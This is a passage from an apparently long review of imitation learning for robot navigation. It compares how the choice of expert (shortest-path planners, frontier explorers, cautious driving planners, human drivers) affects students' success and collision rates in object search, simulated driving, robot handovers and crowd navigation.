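Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful trips, which is 78% for the shortest-path student, 48% for the frontier student and 42% for the human-trained one. The shortest-path student's successful routes are more direct, perhaps because it mostly finds objects close to the start.

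The same kind of student succeeded on up to about 48% of trips in buildings where it had trained. It may have memorised where the objects were and used that knowledge in place of the planner's map, which it could not do in a building it had never entered.

Training on more frontier demonstrations didn't close the gap with human demonstrations. Success stopped improving after 70,000 frontier demonstrations, although the test went up to 150,000. Ramrakhya and colleagues suspect that the frontier demonstrations lack exploration suited to the object. A person looking for a bed can try the bedrooms first, but the frontier expert doesn't prioritize them. However, the 77,000 human demonstrations took about 2,378 hours to collect.

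### What reinforcement learning added

Ramrakhya and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning, in which the student acts on its own and earns a reward only when it succeeds. This raised the success rate of the student trained on human demonstrations from 64.1% to 70.4%.

That student had a head start, so the researchers also compared students with equal success, about 48%, in a set of training buildings. After reinforcement learning, success in new buildings was 66.1% for the human-trained student, 51.3% for the frontier student and 43.6% for the shortest-path student. If the shortest-path student began as the one that scored 6.4%, reinforcement learning added about 37 points. It did not change the order of the experts. The shortest-path student did well in its training buildings, which suggests that it had overfitted to them.

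Another test is less decisive than it looks. The study describes two sets of trips, one chosen to favour the shortest-path student and the other to favour the frontier student. The human-trained student failed every trip in both sets before reinforcement learning but succeeded on 57.2% of each afterwards, compared with 34.8% for the shortest-path student and 43.0% for the frontier student. By the published definition, however, both sets contain all the trips that the human-trained student had failed, so they are the same set, which would explain the identical 57.2%. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since an agent that retries its failures will usually succeed on a few.

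In about 12% of 592 failed trips by the best agent, or roughly 3.6% of all its trips, the agent failed because it kept hitting furniture or parts of the building near the goal. The study's collision data is limited to collisions that stopped the agent from arriving, so it can't show which expert produced the more careful student.

### An agent that learned from shortest paths alone

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) got a very different result with a student trained on about 100,000 shortest paths in 10,000 computer-generated houses. In new houses, the student found the target object on 57.0% of trips, using only colour cameras. It explored, looked into rooms and turned back from dead ends, although its demonstrations never showed searching.

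Ehsani and colleagues suggest that the student learned separate skills from the demonstrations, such as moving between rooms and approaching objects, and combined them when searching. It seems to have had more trouble recognising objects than exploring. A version trained on several tasks found the object on 55.0% of trips, and on 85.0% when the simulator gave it the object's position in its camera image.

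Another student, trained on an exploring expert, reached the goal on only 46.5% of trips. The test had 200 trips, so the 10.5-point lead for shortest paths has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

This exploring expert also differs from the frontier expert in that it has to know where unseen objects are. It enters a room and heads for them until it has seen at least 75% of the objects there. The comparison is therefore between two experts that both use privileged information, and we can learn little about frontier exploration from it. The shortest-path student's 57.0%, about nine times the 6.4% in the previous study, is harder to explain.

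### Frontier exploration comes out ahead again

Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024), in *HM3D-OVON*, returned to scanned buildings and compared the two kinds of planner under four training methods. Each student trained in 145 buildings and then searched new ones for familiar kinds of object. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Training method | Success, shortest-path expert | Success, frontier expert |
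|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| DAgger | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 41.3% |

Yokoyama and colleagues put the frontier expert's advantage at 4.6 to 6.0 points, excluding the third row. In their table, the advantage is 6.0 and 4.7 points for the first two methods but only 3.6 for the last. The spread between runs is 0.6 points or less, so these three differences are unlikely to come from variation in training. The choice of expert made no clear difference in the third row, which Yokoyama and colleagues think is because both cloned students were too weak for reinforcement learning with such a rare reward to improve them much.

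The frontier expert's lead here is also much smaller than the 38.5 points in the 2023 study. Copying an expert that searches helps, but how much depends heavily on the student and the task.

### Why do the results differ?

The four studies differ in several ways at once. This table shows only the students that learned from shortest paths by behaviour cloning:

| Study | Training buildings | Demonstrations | Student's memory | Student's sensors | Success |
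|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2022 | 56 scanned | 114,000 | recurrent | colour, depth, position | 4.4% |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2023 | at most 120 scanned | 240,000 | recurrent | colour, position | 6.4% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 10,000 generated | about 100,000 | transformer | two colour cameras | 57.0% |
| Yokoyama and colleagues | 145 scanned | 7.25 million | transformer | one colour camera | 5.1% |

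The most successful student had the fewest demonstrations, so the amount of data can't be the main reason. Ehsani and colleagues point to the variety of houses. When they kept the number of demonstrations the same but took them from only 100 houses, success fell from 57.0% to 43.5%. Variety matters, but 43.5% is still far above the results from a similar number of scanned buildings.

Memory also affects success, because a searching agent has to remember where it has been. A recurrent network must compress its whole past into one summary, while a transformer can use individual past moments. When Ehsani and colleagues replaced the transformer with a recurrent network in the agent they trained on several tasks, success fell from 55.0% to 44.7%. Training the transformer on stretches of 10 steps instead of 100 lowered success to 34.0%. But Yokoyama and colleagues also used a transformer with a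 100-step memory, and their shortest-path student succeeded on only 5.1% of trips.

Extra kinds of sensor don't explain the difference either, since the 2022 student had depth and position sensors and did worst. The 57.0% student's two cameras might have helped, because they point at right angles to each other and so show more of each room, but nobody tested this separately. Using an older network to interpret the images reduced success from 55.0% to 19.6%, but Yokoyama and colleagues used a network from the same family as the best one.

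The remaining explanations are the buildings and the exploring experts, the two reasons Yokoyama and colleagues give. The generated houses average 4.5 rooms, and some have only one. Yokoyama and colleagues describe these houses as smaller and less cluttered than the scanned buildings. In a small house, a student may succeed without a systematic search by going through doorways and approaching anything that resembles its target. This seems the most plausible explanation for the 57.0%, but it remains a conjecture because none of the four studies trained the same student in both kinds of building.

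A difference between the exploring experts can explain why the studies rank exploration differently. One expert heads for objects it has not seen, and the other heads for unexplored space, which its student can learn to recognise. This difference can't explain why one shortest-path student did so well.

### What object-search agents copy now

*IntentNav* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that shortest paths are still common in training data, sometimes with exploration added. But two of the strongest recent agents learned from experts that search.

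*IntentNav* reuses about 24,000 of the human demonstrations from 2022. Its student uses a map of the area seen so far to pick which frontier to visit next, rather than copying the workers' individual steps, and a conventional planner handles the walking. It found the object on 82.2% of trips on one widely used test, compared with 35.4% for a student that copied single steps from camera images and 58.7% for picking frontiers at random until the object came into view. The kind of choice a student learns to make can therefore matter as much as which expert it copies.

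*StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained the other agent on about 3.1 million generated frontier-exploration demonstrations. On what appears to be the same test, it succeeded on 83.0% of trips. On a second test with more kinds of object, it succeeded on 49.9%, against 53.8% for the human-trained agent. The two agents differ in too many ways to compare their experts directly, but the frontier-trained agent used over a hundred times as many demonstrations to reach similar results.

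Liu and colleagues also tested giving the student information that only its expert had, much as the previous section proposed for hidden people. Their expert recognises the target from the simulator's labels, while the student must use camera images. On a corrected set of trips with unfamiliar kinds of object, the student succeeded on 69.6%. When it received the true labels and the distance to the target, it succeeded on 91.6%, close to the expert's 96.1%. So this student had learned to search almost as well as its expert, and most of the gap between them came from its difficulty in recognising the target and judging its distance.

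These tests let the agent slide along obstacles, so hitting a wall hinders it little. Searching also makes trips longer, which in an occupied building would give the agent more chances to meet people. Choosing an expert only by how often its students reach the goal could therefore lead to more collisions per trip, though none of these experiments can show whether it does.

*FOM-Nav* (2025) uses an expert that compromises between searching and taking the shortest path. The expert explores frontiers, but picks the one with the smallest average distance to the robot and the target. This makes the demonstrations more direct and avoids the cost of collecting them from people, but it reintroduces some privileged information, because the student has to choose a frontier without knowing where the target is.

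In *Hydra-Nav* (2026), training on shortest paths alone lowered success by 25.4% on one set of scanned buildings and by 10.5% on a test with unfamiliar kinds of object, compared with training that included exploration. The shortest-path student still had the higher SPL, so choosing an expert by efficiency alone would have meant picking the one whose student reached the goal less often. Liu and colleagues object to SPL for this task because it compares the agent with one that already knows where the object is. The shortest-path expert is efficient because it has that knowledge, which its student lacks, so it is a poor expert to copy even in an empty building.

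## When has changing the expert made the student safer?

As in object search, researchers often train driving agents in simulators to copy a planner with hidden information. The planner reacts to cars and pedestrians that the student's cameras can't see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed such a planner and trained the same kind of student on the old and new versions. The student trained on the new version had about half as many collisions per kilometre, whereas the cautious expert in the 2024 indoor study had made no clear difference.

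### An expert limited to the student's view

The study uses CARLA, a driving simulator. The student, a network called TFv5, receives camera images, laser distance measurements and the next target point on its route. It learns by behaviour cloning.

The old expert, PDM-Lite, finds a route with A\* and adjusts it to get past parked obstacles. It then sets its speed by predicting whether its bounding box, a 3D box around the car, will overlap with anyone else's. It bases these predictions on the exact position, speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, including those behind buildings. This precision lets the expert pass close to others without hitting them. A student that tries the same manoeuvre from camera images has to estimate those speeds, and a small error can cause a collision.

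Better-driving experts used to produce better students. In an earlier draft, Nguyen and colleagues mention a previous expert that received *more* privileged information, which improved both its own driving and its student's. But students have since levelled off well below their experts, so the new expert is meant to be easier to copy, not better at driving. It differs from PDM-Lite in several ways:

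- It ignores vehicles and pedestrians that the student's sensors can't detect, and it reacts only to traffic lights within the camera's view.
- It stops for a moving pedestrian once enough of the person is visible, instead of waiting until it predicts a collision.
- It slows down at night, in rain and fog, on narrow streets lined with parked cars, and before junctions where something blocks the view.
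- When it turns across other traffic without a protected signal, it doubles the length, width and height of the other vehicles' boxes in its collision checks. A car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide then counts as 9 m by 4 m, which adds a margin of 1 m on each side.

The slowdown before obscured junctions resembles slowing at every blind corner, the kind of caution a student can copy.

The *Supplementary Material for LEAD* lists slowdowns for poor visibility that total at most 1.75 m/s, so the expert still reaches 23.7 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit. It also lists larger changes. The speed cap inside urban junctions falls from about 64 to 25 km/h, and the minimum distance to a bicycle rises from 1 m to 6 m.

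### Fewer collisions, mostly with other vehicles

CARLA's driving score combines arrival and safety in one number:

$$DS = RC \times \prod_j p_j^{n_j}$$

$RC$ is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that type. An agent that completes its route but hits one pedestrian (factor 0.5) and one vehicle (factor 0.6) scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30. An agent that stops after 60% of the route with no infractions scores 60.

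Nguyen and colleagues used two sets of routes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km each, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. They collected the same amount of data with each expert, over the same area, and trained three students on each dataset. The student scores are averages over the three:

| Measure | Old expert | New expert | Old expert's student | New expert's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
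| Driving score, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 34.05 ± 1.50 |
| Route completion, Longest6 v2 (%) | 100 | 93 | 70.68 ± 8.24 | 62.68 ± 11.30 |
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 | 83.56 ± 0.32 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |

The gain on the long routes is 11.5 points. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, a 95% interval for that gain runs from about 2 to 21 points, so the new expert probably helped, but three students per expert are too few to measure the gain precisely. The gain on the short routes is only 1.4 points. An agent has less time to make a mistake on a 150 m route, and the old expert's student already scored well there.

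The new expert is somewhat safer than the old one but somewhat less likely to reach the end of long routes, much like the cautious expert indoors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the expert's own performance stayed the same, which is true of its driving score. On the long routes, however, it completes 7 percentage points less of the distance and makes up for this with fewer penalties. On Bench2Drive, it completes 96.6% of routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for the old expert.

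The students may have made a similar exchange. The new expert's student completed 8 points less of the long routes, although a difference of that size could be chance, given how much the three students varied. Stopping early can also raise the driving score, because an agent that covers less distance has fewer chances to collect penalties. The number of infractions per kilometre is therefore a better measure of safety. The draft gives these rates, shown here per 100 km:

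| Infraction | Penalty factor | Old expert's student | New expert's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 5 | 2 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 137 | 65 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 46 | 33 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 58 | 5 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.80 | 18 | 5 |

Total collisions fell from 188 to 100 per 100 km, with decreases in all three kinds. Because this rate accounts for the distance covered, the drop isn't just a result of the student stopping sooner.

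The pedestrian figures rest on very few collisions. The 36 routes total about 72 km. Based on how much of the routes the students completed, the old expert's three students drove about 153 km in total and hit about eight pedestrians, while the new expert's three students drove about 135 km and hit about three. A difference this small can easily arise by chance. The vehicle collisions, about 209 and 88, are much stronger evidence of a difference.

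Fewer pedestrian collisions also contribute little to the rise in the driving score. The score multiplies penalties together, so their logarithms add, and each infraction's share of the improvement can be calculated. By this measure, vehicle collisions account for about 55% of the fall in penalties per kilometre, red lights for 29% and pedestrian collisions for only 3%. A designer who cares mainly about pedestrians would therefore learn little from the driving score alone.

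In one example on the *LEAD* project page, a student trained on the old expert brakes too late and hits a pedestrian in clear weather, while a student trained on the new expert brakes early and waits. This is a single chosen scene, but it is consistent with the change in how the expert treats pedestrians.

### Was it the caution or the matched information?

The new expert drives more carefully and uses less hidden information. Nguyen and colleagues changed both before collecting the data, so we can't tell from their comparison how much each change contributed.

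The draft and the later version report the same scores, a gain from 22.51 to 34.05, but describe the change to the expert differently. The draft attributes the gain to hiding from the expert any objects that the student can't see. The later version describes an expert that also brakes sooner, slows in bad conditions and leaves larger margins. If the later description is right, some of the gain that the draft attributed to visibility may have come from caution.

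Running red lights fell the most of any infraction, by a factor of about 12, and keeping a greater distance from other road users wouldn't obviously cause that. A better explanation is that the new expert stops where the light is still in the camera's view, so the student's image shows the reason for stopping. Either explanation could account for the change in collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, because an expert that stops early for a visible person both leaves more room and gives the student a clearer cue to brake.

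Two more experts could separate the effect of caution from the effect of matching the expert's information to the student's. The first would keep the old expert's full information but drive as carefully as the new one. The second would use only what the student can see but keep the old speeds and margins. If the first expert's student were as safe as the new expert's student, caution alone would be enough. If the second expert's student were as safe, matched information alone would be enough. Safety might also require both changes.

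Li and colleagues' cautious expert resembles the first of these, since it is careful and knows where everyone is, and its student was no safer overall. It is therefore plausible that a student can learn an expert's caution only when both have the same information, but an indoor agent and a car differ in too many ways for the two studies to establish this.

Hiding information from an expert can also make the expert less safe, because it no longer brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues see a benefit in this. The new expert sometimes pulls into an unsafe gap, as its student might, and then has to recover. Its demonstrations therefore include some recoveries, which an expert that avoids all unsafe situations rarely provides.

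Changing the student also reduced collisions. Nguyen and colleagues next kept the expert the same and changed how the student handles its route, including giving it three target points instead of one. Vehicle collisions fell from 65 to 42 per 100 km and collisions with fixed objects from 33 to 1, while pedestrian collisions rounded to zero. Route completion stayed at 63%, but the student strayed far off its route 33 times per 100 km, up from 10.

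The final student, which also had more data and better sensors, still had difficulty on routes of about 12 km in an unfamiliar town. It completed 39.7% of the distance, compared with 50.2% for the older student and 83.4% for the old expert. It was safer than the older student, though, with fewer penalties relative to the distance it covered.

### Safer demonstrations for taking an object from a person

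The driving study can't separate the effect of caution from the effect of information, but an experiment on robot handovers removed the expert's safety rules one at a time. In *MobileH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-armed wheeled robot to approach a person and take an object from their hand. A handover succeeds if the robot grips the object securely without a collision. It fails if the robot touches the person, drops the object or takes longer than 15 seconds.

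The expert is a planner that starts with a rough path and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a set of penalties. Three of them matter here:

- **Future obstacle avoidance** penalises collisions between the robot and the person at each moment in a coming period, not just the present one. The planner can do this because the simulator tells it where the person will be.
- **Final-pose constraints** make the robot finish in front of the person. Without them, it might stand behind someone and reach around to take the object, which avoids contact but could frighten them.
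- **The imitation-friendly loss** favours paths on which the cameras get a good view of the object. A separate network tries to work out the object's position from the images, and the penalty is high where that network would make large errors.

The researchers removed each one in turn, generated new demonstrations and trained a student on them. They tested the students with people who simply walk up and hand over an object, with people who move in more complex ways (such as running or coming down stairs), and with recorded human hand movements. The table gives percentages:

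| Expert's demonstrations | Success, simple | Success, complex | Success, recorded | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 63.8 | 53.4 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| No future obstacle avoidance | 58.7 | 48.5 | 75.7 | 16.1 |
| No final-pose constraints | 58.4 | 43.2 | 69.4 | 19.8 |
| No imitation-friendly loss | 56.8 | 46.4 | 56.9 | not reported |
| Camera always turned to the object | 54.0 | 42.8 | 56.0 | not reported |

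Adding future obstacle avoidance to the expert cut the student's contact with people by about a third, from 16.1% to 10.9%, and adding final-pose constraints cut it by 45%, from 19.8% to 10.9%. These results are direct evidence that a more careful expert can produce a student that touches people less. With test sets of this size, the choice of test scenes alone could shift these differences by about 3 points, less than the 5.2 and 8.9 points observed. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for these variants, so it is unknown how much students trained from the same expert would vary.

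Caution increased success in the handover task. Average success was 4.0 points lower without future obstacle avoidance and 8.0 points lower without the final-pose constraints. Touching the person counts as a failure, so a student that avoids contact also completes more handovers. In the 2024 indoor simulator, by contrast, an agent could come too close to someone and still get credit for arriving.

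An expert's hidden information may do little harm when the student can estimate it from what it sees. This expert knows where the person will move next, so it uses even more privileged information than the old driving expert. By the averaging argument, its student shouldn't be able to copy actions that depend on information it lacks. But a person's next movement is often predictable from their current one, and this student sees both the person's body and how it is moving. Students that lacked the motion information succeeded 12.1 points less often on average, and those that couldn't see the body succeeded 12.5 points less often.

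The demonstrations also contain much more interaction with people. Every handover ends beside a person, so the expert's safety rules can affect a large part of each demonstration. In the 2024 indoor data, the two experts probably disagreed at only one or two steps in a hundred.

The imitation-friendly loss had the largest effect on success, although it has nothing to do with avoiding people. Removing it lowered success by 11.6 points on average. A simpler rule, which kept the camera turned towards the object to help the student see, did worse than no such rule. The robot often stalled while trying to line up its camera, and these awkward movements made the expert harder for the student to copy.

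The full system also ran on a real robot, where it completed 43 of 60 handovers, compared with 21 of 60 for an adapted older method. The two systems differ in more than their demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safety rules contributed on real hardware.

### Penalising the expert for actions the student can't predict

The driving and handover researchers had to decide by hand which changes would make their experts easier to copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, automated that decision. Their expert is a network that learns by reinforcement learning, and it trains at the same time as its student. It maximises

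$$\tilde{J}(\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) - D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s), \pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the expert, $\pi_S$ is the student, and $r(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The average is over the states the expert visits. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the expert's:

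$$D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the expert assigns high probability to an action that the student assigns low probability. The idea comes from a bound on how much worse the student can do than its expert. Like the bound for behaviour cloning, this bound grows with the square of the effective length of a trip, but it shrinks as the two policies become more alike.

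At the blind corner, the informed expert detours on the 20% of trips when someone is there, so its student gives the detour a probability of 0.2. The penalty is $\ln(1/0.2)$, or about 1.61, when the expert detours and $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22, when it goes straight, for an average of 0.50 over all trips. An expert that always does the same thing at this corner has no penalty once its student has learned to imitate it.

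A lower penalty doesn't have to mean a safer expert, however. Take the same 8 m route, 14 m detour and collision cost of $\lambda$ metres as before, and let each unit of the new penalty cost $\alpha$ metres. The informed expert then has an average cost of $9.2 + 0.5\alpha$. It stops using its hidden information once this exceeds the cheaper of the two fixed choices:

| Collision cost, $\lambda$ | Always straight | Always detour | The expert stops using hidden information when | It then |
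|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 | 14 | $\alpha > 5.6$ | always goes straight |
| 50 m | 18 | 14 | $\alpha > 9.6$ | always detours |

In both cases, the penalty produces an expert that the student can copy. But when the ordinary reward deducts 20 m for a collision, copying that expert leads the student to collide on 20 trips in 100. The designer still has to set this deduction high enough to discourage collisions.

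Computing the penalty exactly is slow because it requires a camera image for the student at every step of the expert's training. Messikommer and colleagues instead train a third network to predict the student's action from the expert's inputs, and produce images for only a sample of the steps. They add the penalty to the reward, which discourages the expert from entering states where the student would act differently. They also add it to the expert's training loss, which pulls the expert's actions directly towards the student's.

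The first test was a maze surrounded by open floor. The expert could distinguish the safe path through the maze from deadly lava, but the two looked identical to the student. An expert trained in the usual way went through the maze, and its students failed to copy it with either behaviour cloning or DAgger. With the penalty, the expert learned to walk around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run. The longer route is sub-optimal for an agent that can recognise lava, but it was the right route to demonstrate to this student.

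### A drone that learns to look where it is going

The second test is closer to collision avoidance. A simulated drone had to follow a commanded velocity through a space with four pillars, each with a radius of 1.5 m. The expert knew where the pillars were, while the student had only a camera with a limited view. The figures are for the students:

| Training method | Success rate | Angle between camera and flight direction | Obstacles seen per flight |
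|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 75.5° | 1.92 |
| DAgger | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 78.6° | 2.42 |
| Joint training, no penalty | 0.38 ± 0.11 | 63.2° | 2.61 |
| Joint training with the penalty | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 32.2° | 3.51 |

Every expert succeeded on more than 98% of flights, so nobody could have told from the experts' scores how badly some of their students would do. An expert that knows where the pillars are can fly past them sideways or backwards, but its student then has to avoid pillars it can't see. With the penalty, the expert learned to point the camera roughly where it was flying, although nobody had added a reward for that.

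Most of the improvement in success, though, came from joint training without the penalty, which raised success from 0.08 to 0.38. In that version, the expert and student share the last part of their networks, but the student doesn't influence how the expert behaves. Adding the penalty raised success by another 0.08, which could easily be chance with three training runs per method. The camera angle is better evidence that the expert's behaviour changed in a useful way. Even the best student failed on more than half of its flights.

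The evidence for the penalty is clearer in a third test, where a robot arm had to open a drawer and could block the camera's view of the handle. Over five training runs, students succeeded on 88% of attempts with the penalty and 61% without it. Removing only the penalty's effect on the reward lowered the success rate to 74%, and removing only its direct effect on the network lowered the rate to 47%. The expert learned to keep its arm out of the camera's view of the handle. The paper's text gives the best success rate as 77%, apparently because it describes a run with a different penalty weight.

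None of these tests involved people. The method also needs an expert that can learn, and the A\* planners of Li and colleagues have fixed rules that training can't adjust. Nguyen and colleagues say they changed their driving expert by hand partly because the best driving experts often follow rules and joint training requires many computationally demanding interactions with the simulator. An alternative that none of these studies tried would be to add a penalty to each part of a planner's map where the student tends to predict the wrong action. This would keep the planner but favour routes the student can follow.

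### Training the expert with unreliable movements

Song and colleagues changed the expert without using the student. They trained experts to control simulated walking bodies while adding random errors, known as motor noise, to every movement. They then used DAgger to train students that saw only images. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5 during the expert's training, but 0.2 for all the students.

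Some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, even though that expert had trained under the right conditions. The improvement was substantial for a simulated human body and modest for a dog. The experts with better students also tended to have lower action-prediction error, which measures how much an expert's action depends on things the student can't determine.

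A navigation example suggests why this might work. Suppose a robot has to pass through a gap that leaves 50 cm to spare on each side. If its steering is perfect, every line through the gap is equally good, and an expert might hug the left side in one situation and the right side in a nearly identical one. A student that can't tell the two situations apart has no consistent action to learn. If the robot can drift by up to 40 cm, only lines near the middle are safe, so the expert chooses almost the same line in both situations. This steering noise makes the expert easier to copy and more careful to keep its distance from obstacles.

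Too much noise would undo the benefit. If the robot could drift by 60 cm, no line would be completely safe, and the expert might again switch between very different actions. Song and colleagues also note that even in their simplified model, noise doesn't guarantee more consistent actions, because the expert could still choose inconsistently among the actions that remain safe.

When the students' movements had no random errors, the benefit disappeared, and the best expert to copy was the one trained without noise. Song and colleagues think the student could then work out nearly everything it needed from its images, so a smoother expert had little to add. They treat the result as a proof of concept, and they measured how well the bodies walked, not how often they hit anything. For a navigation robot, the next step would be to train experts to move around people, each with a different amount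 of motor noise, and count their students' collisions.

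## Do people make safer experts than planners?

Nguyen and colleagues had to specify their driving expert's caution as margins and speed limits. A person steering a robot through a crowd will slow down, yield and go around people who are talking without anyone defining a safe distance. People also slow down at blind corners because they can't see through walls, and a student can copy that caution.

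Human steering may also keep a robot further from pedestrians. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (2022) compares a robot that drove itself through real crowds with one that a person on board steered while a planner avoided obstacles. The minimum distance to pedestrians was significantly larger when the person steered, though neither robot had learned from demonstrations.

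### Driving a robot around a campus

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) contains 8.7 hours of human driving for robots to learn from. Four people, including two of the researchers, used a joystick to steer a four-legged robot and a wheeled one around a university campus in Texas, walking about 2 m behind. They covered 25 miles in 138 trips, at busy times. Only six trips include a blind corner, so even a large set of human demonstrations can contain few examples of the caution that is useful there.

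The researchers used behaviour cloning to train a student to predict the joystick commands from laser scans and motion data. They also gave the student the route and speeds suggested by move_base, a standard planner that finds a path around obstacles but has no rules about people.

Fourteen participants then met the four-legged robot indoors, which the student controlled on some runs and the planner on others. In one scenario the participant stood still in the robot's path, and in the other the two started 10 m apart and swapped places. Participants rated how safe they felt on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the student an average of 4.71 and the planner 2.89. They also rated how considerate the robot was, with averages of 4.39 for the student and 2.86 for the planner.

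These differences are large, but the scenarios were simple, with one person at a time and no crowds or doorways. The ratings also measure how safe people felt, not how often the robot hit anyone. The test compares a student trained on human demonstrations with a planner. To choose an expert, a designer would need to compare that student with one trained on the planner's demonstrations.

### The student's lead did not hold up

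Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, who include several of the same researchers, tested a student trained on SCAND in three kinds of encounter. Ten people took part in each scenario and met each method five times. The table shows their average ratings out of 5:

| Robot | Encounter | Planner | Student | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
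| Wheeled | intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled | doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Four-legged | head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Four-legged | intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Four-legged | doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The student beat the planner in three cases and lost in three. The head-on encounter with the four-legged robot closely resembles the 2022 test in which the two swapped places, but this time the planner scored slightly higher. The questions were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. On the wheeled robot, the student was inconsistent in most runs, either failing to reach the goal or needing the researchers to step in to prevent a collision with the participant or the surroundings.

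The hybrid uses the planner by default and switches to the student when a classifier predicts that the planner's path will differ too much from a person's. If the robot gets too close to an obstacle, the planner takes over again for a few seconds. The hybrid had the highest rating in four of the six cases.

Raj and colleagues also compared planners with the human drivers on the recorded trips. In over 80% of situations, move_base planned a path that stayed within 1 m of the driver's. As with the two indoor experts, the driver and the planner seem to disagree only occasionally. But a 1 m difference can determine whether a robot hits someone, and the comparison ignores timing, so a planner that never slowed down could still match the driver's path.

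Karnan (2024) reports in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* that planners with built-in rules about people, at their default settings, matched the human paths in about 60% to 75% of situations, less often than move_base did. Making a planner more cautious can therefore make it less like a careful human driver.

### People don't all avoid each other in the same way

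Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two of their drivers using ten seconds of driving, and it was right 74% of the time. They conclude that there is more than one considerate way to drive. But the classifier's input also included the joystick commands, so it may have partly recognised habits that have nothing to do with people.

Different styles can be a problem for a student that predicts a continuous number, such as a steering angle, by minimising the squared error. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a person 0.8 m to the left and half pass 0.8 m to the right. If $x$ is the student's sideways position, its average error is

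$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - 0.8)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 0.8)^2 = x^2 + 0.64$$

This is smallest at $x = 0$, which takes the robot straight into the person. Both drivers are safe, but their average is not.

Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) designed the student in *Ratatouille* to avoid this averaging. The student first chooses left, straight or right, then predicts an exact turn within that choice. It succeeded on 98.1% of simulated trips, compared with 93.5% for a version that predicted the turn directly. Averaging may therefore be a smaller problem in practice than the example suggests, at least when the student knows where people have been moving.

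### The same demonstrations can produce very different students

Han and colleagues recorded 11 hours of driving on a busy campus. A controller followed a set path, and a human driver took over when necessary. The robot follows the controller in 73% of the data, so a student policy could achieve a fairly low loss while ignoring people.

Ordinary behaviour cloning on this data succeeded on 27.8% of 108 simulated trips, while the improved training method succeeded on 98.1%. On a real robot, the improved method raised success from 38% to 79% of 24 trips and reduced collisions from 0.06 to 0.01 per metre. An imitation policy modelled on SCAND's did worst, with 25% success and 0.08 collisions per metre.

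Three changes mattered most. The researchers added a mirror image of every scene, so that a pass on the left also became an example of a pass on the right. They also discouraged large network weights and regularly nudged the weights towards random values, which may help the network keep learning. To address the shortage of encounters, they gave the network less capacity to represent the path than to represent people, but this helped only slightly.

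Both students learned from the same human driver, so the sixfold drop in collisions on the real robot came entirely from the learning method. One student's poor imitation is therefore weak evidence against human experts. The driver also had more information than the student, because people can read intentions from body language, while the robot received only positions. Han and colleagues suggest using virtual reality goggles to limit the driver to the robot's view.

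### Learning from people who film their walks

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 walking-tour videos from 29 cities, because steering a robot by hand takes time. From each 20-second clip, software estimates the camera's path, where the ground is clear and how nearby pedestrians move. A simulated robot can move freely through the resulting scene while the pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

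The person holding the camera serves as the expert. The researchers trained one student to copy the walkers' movements and another by reinforcement learning from scratch. The second earned 5 points for reaching the goal, lost 5 for a collision and gained half a point for each metre of progress, with small penalties for delay, reversing and sudden turns. The tests used 2,155 clips from cities that were not in the training data. All figures are percentages:

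| Who controls the robot | Success | Pedestrian collisions | Other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded walker | 72 | 21 | 7 |
| Student that imitates walkers | 55.3 | 32.1 | 11.2 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 91.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 90.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

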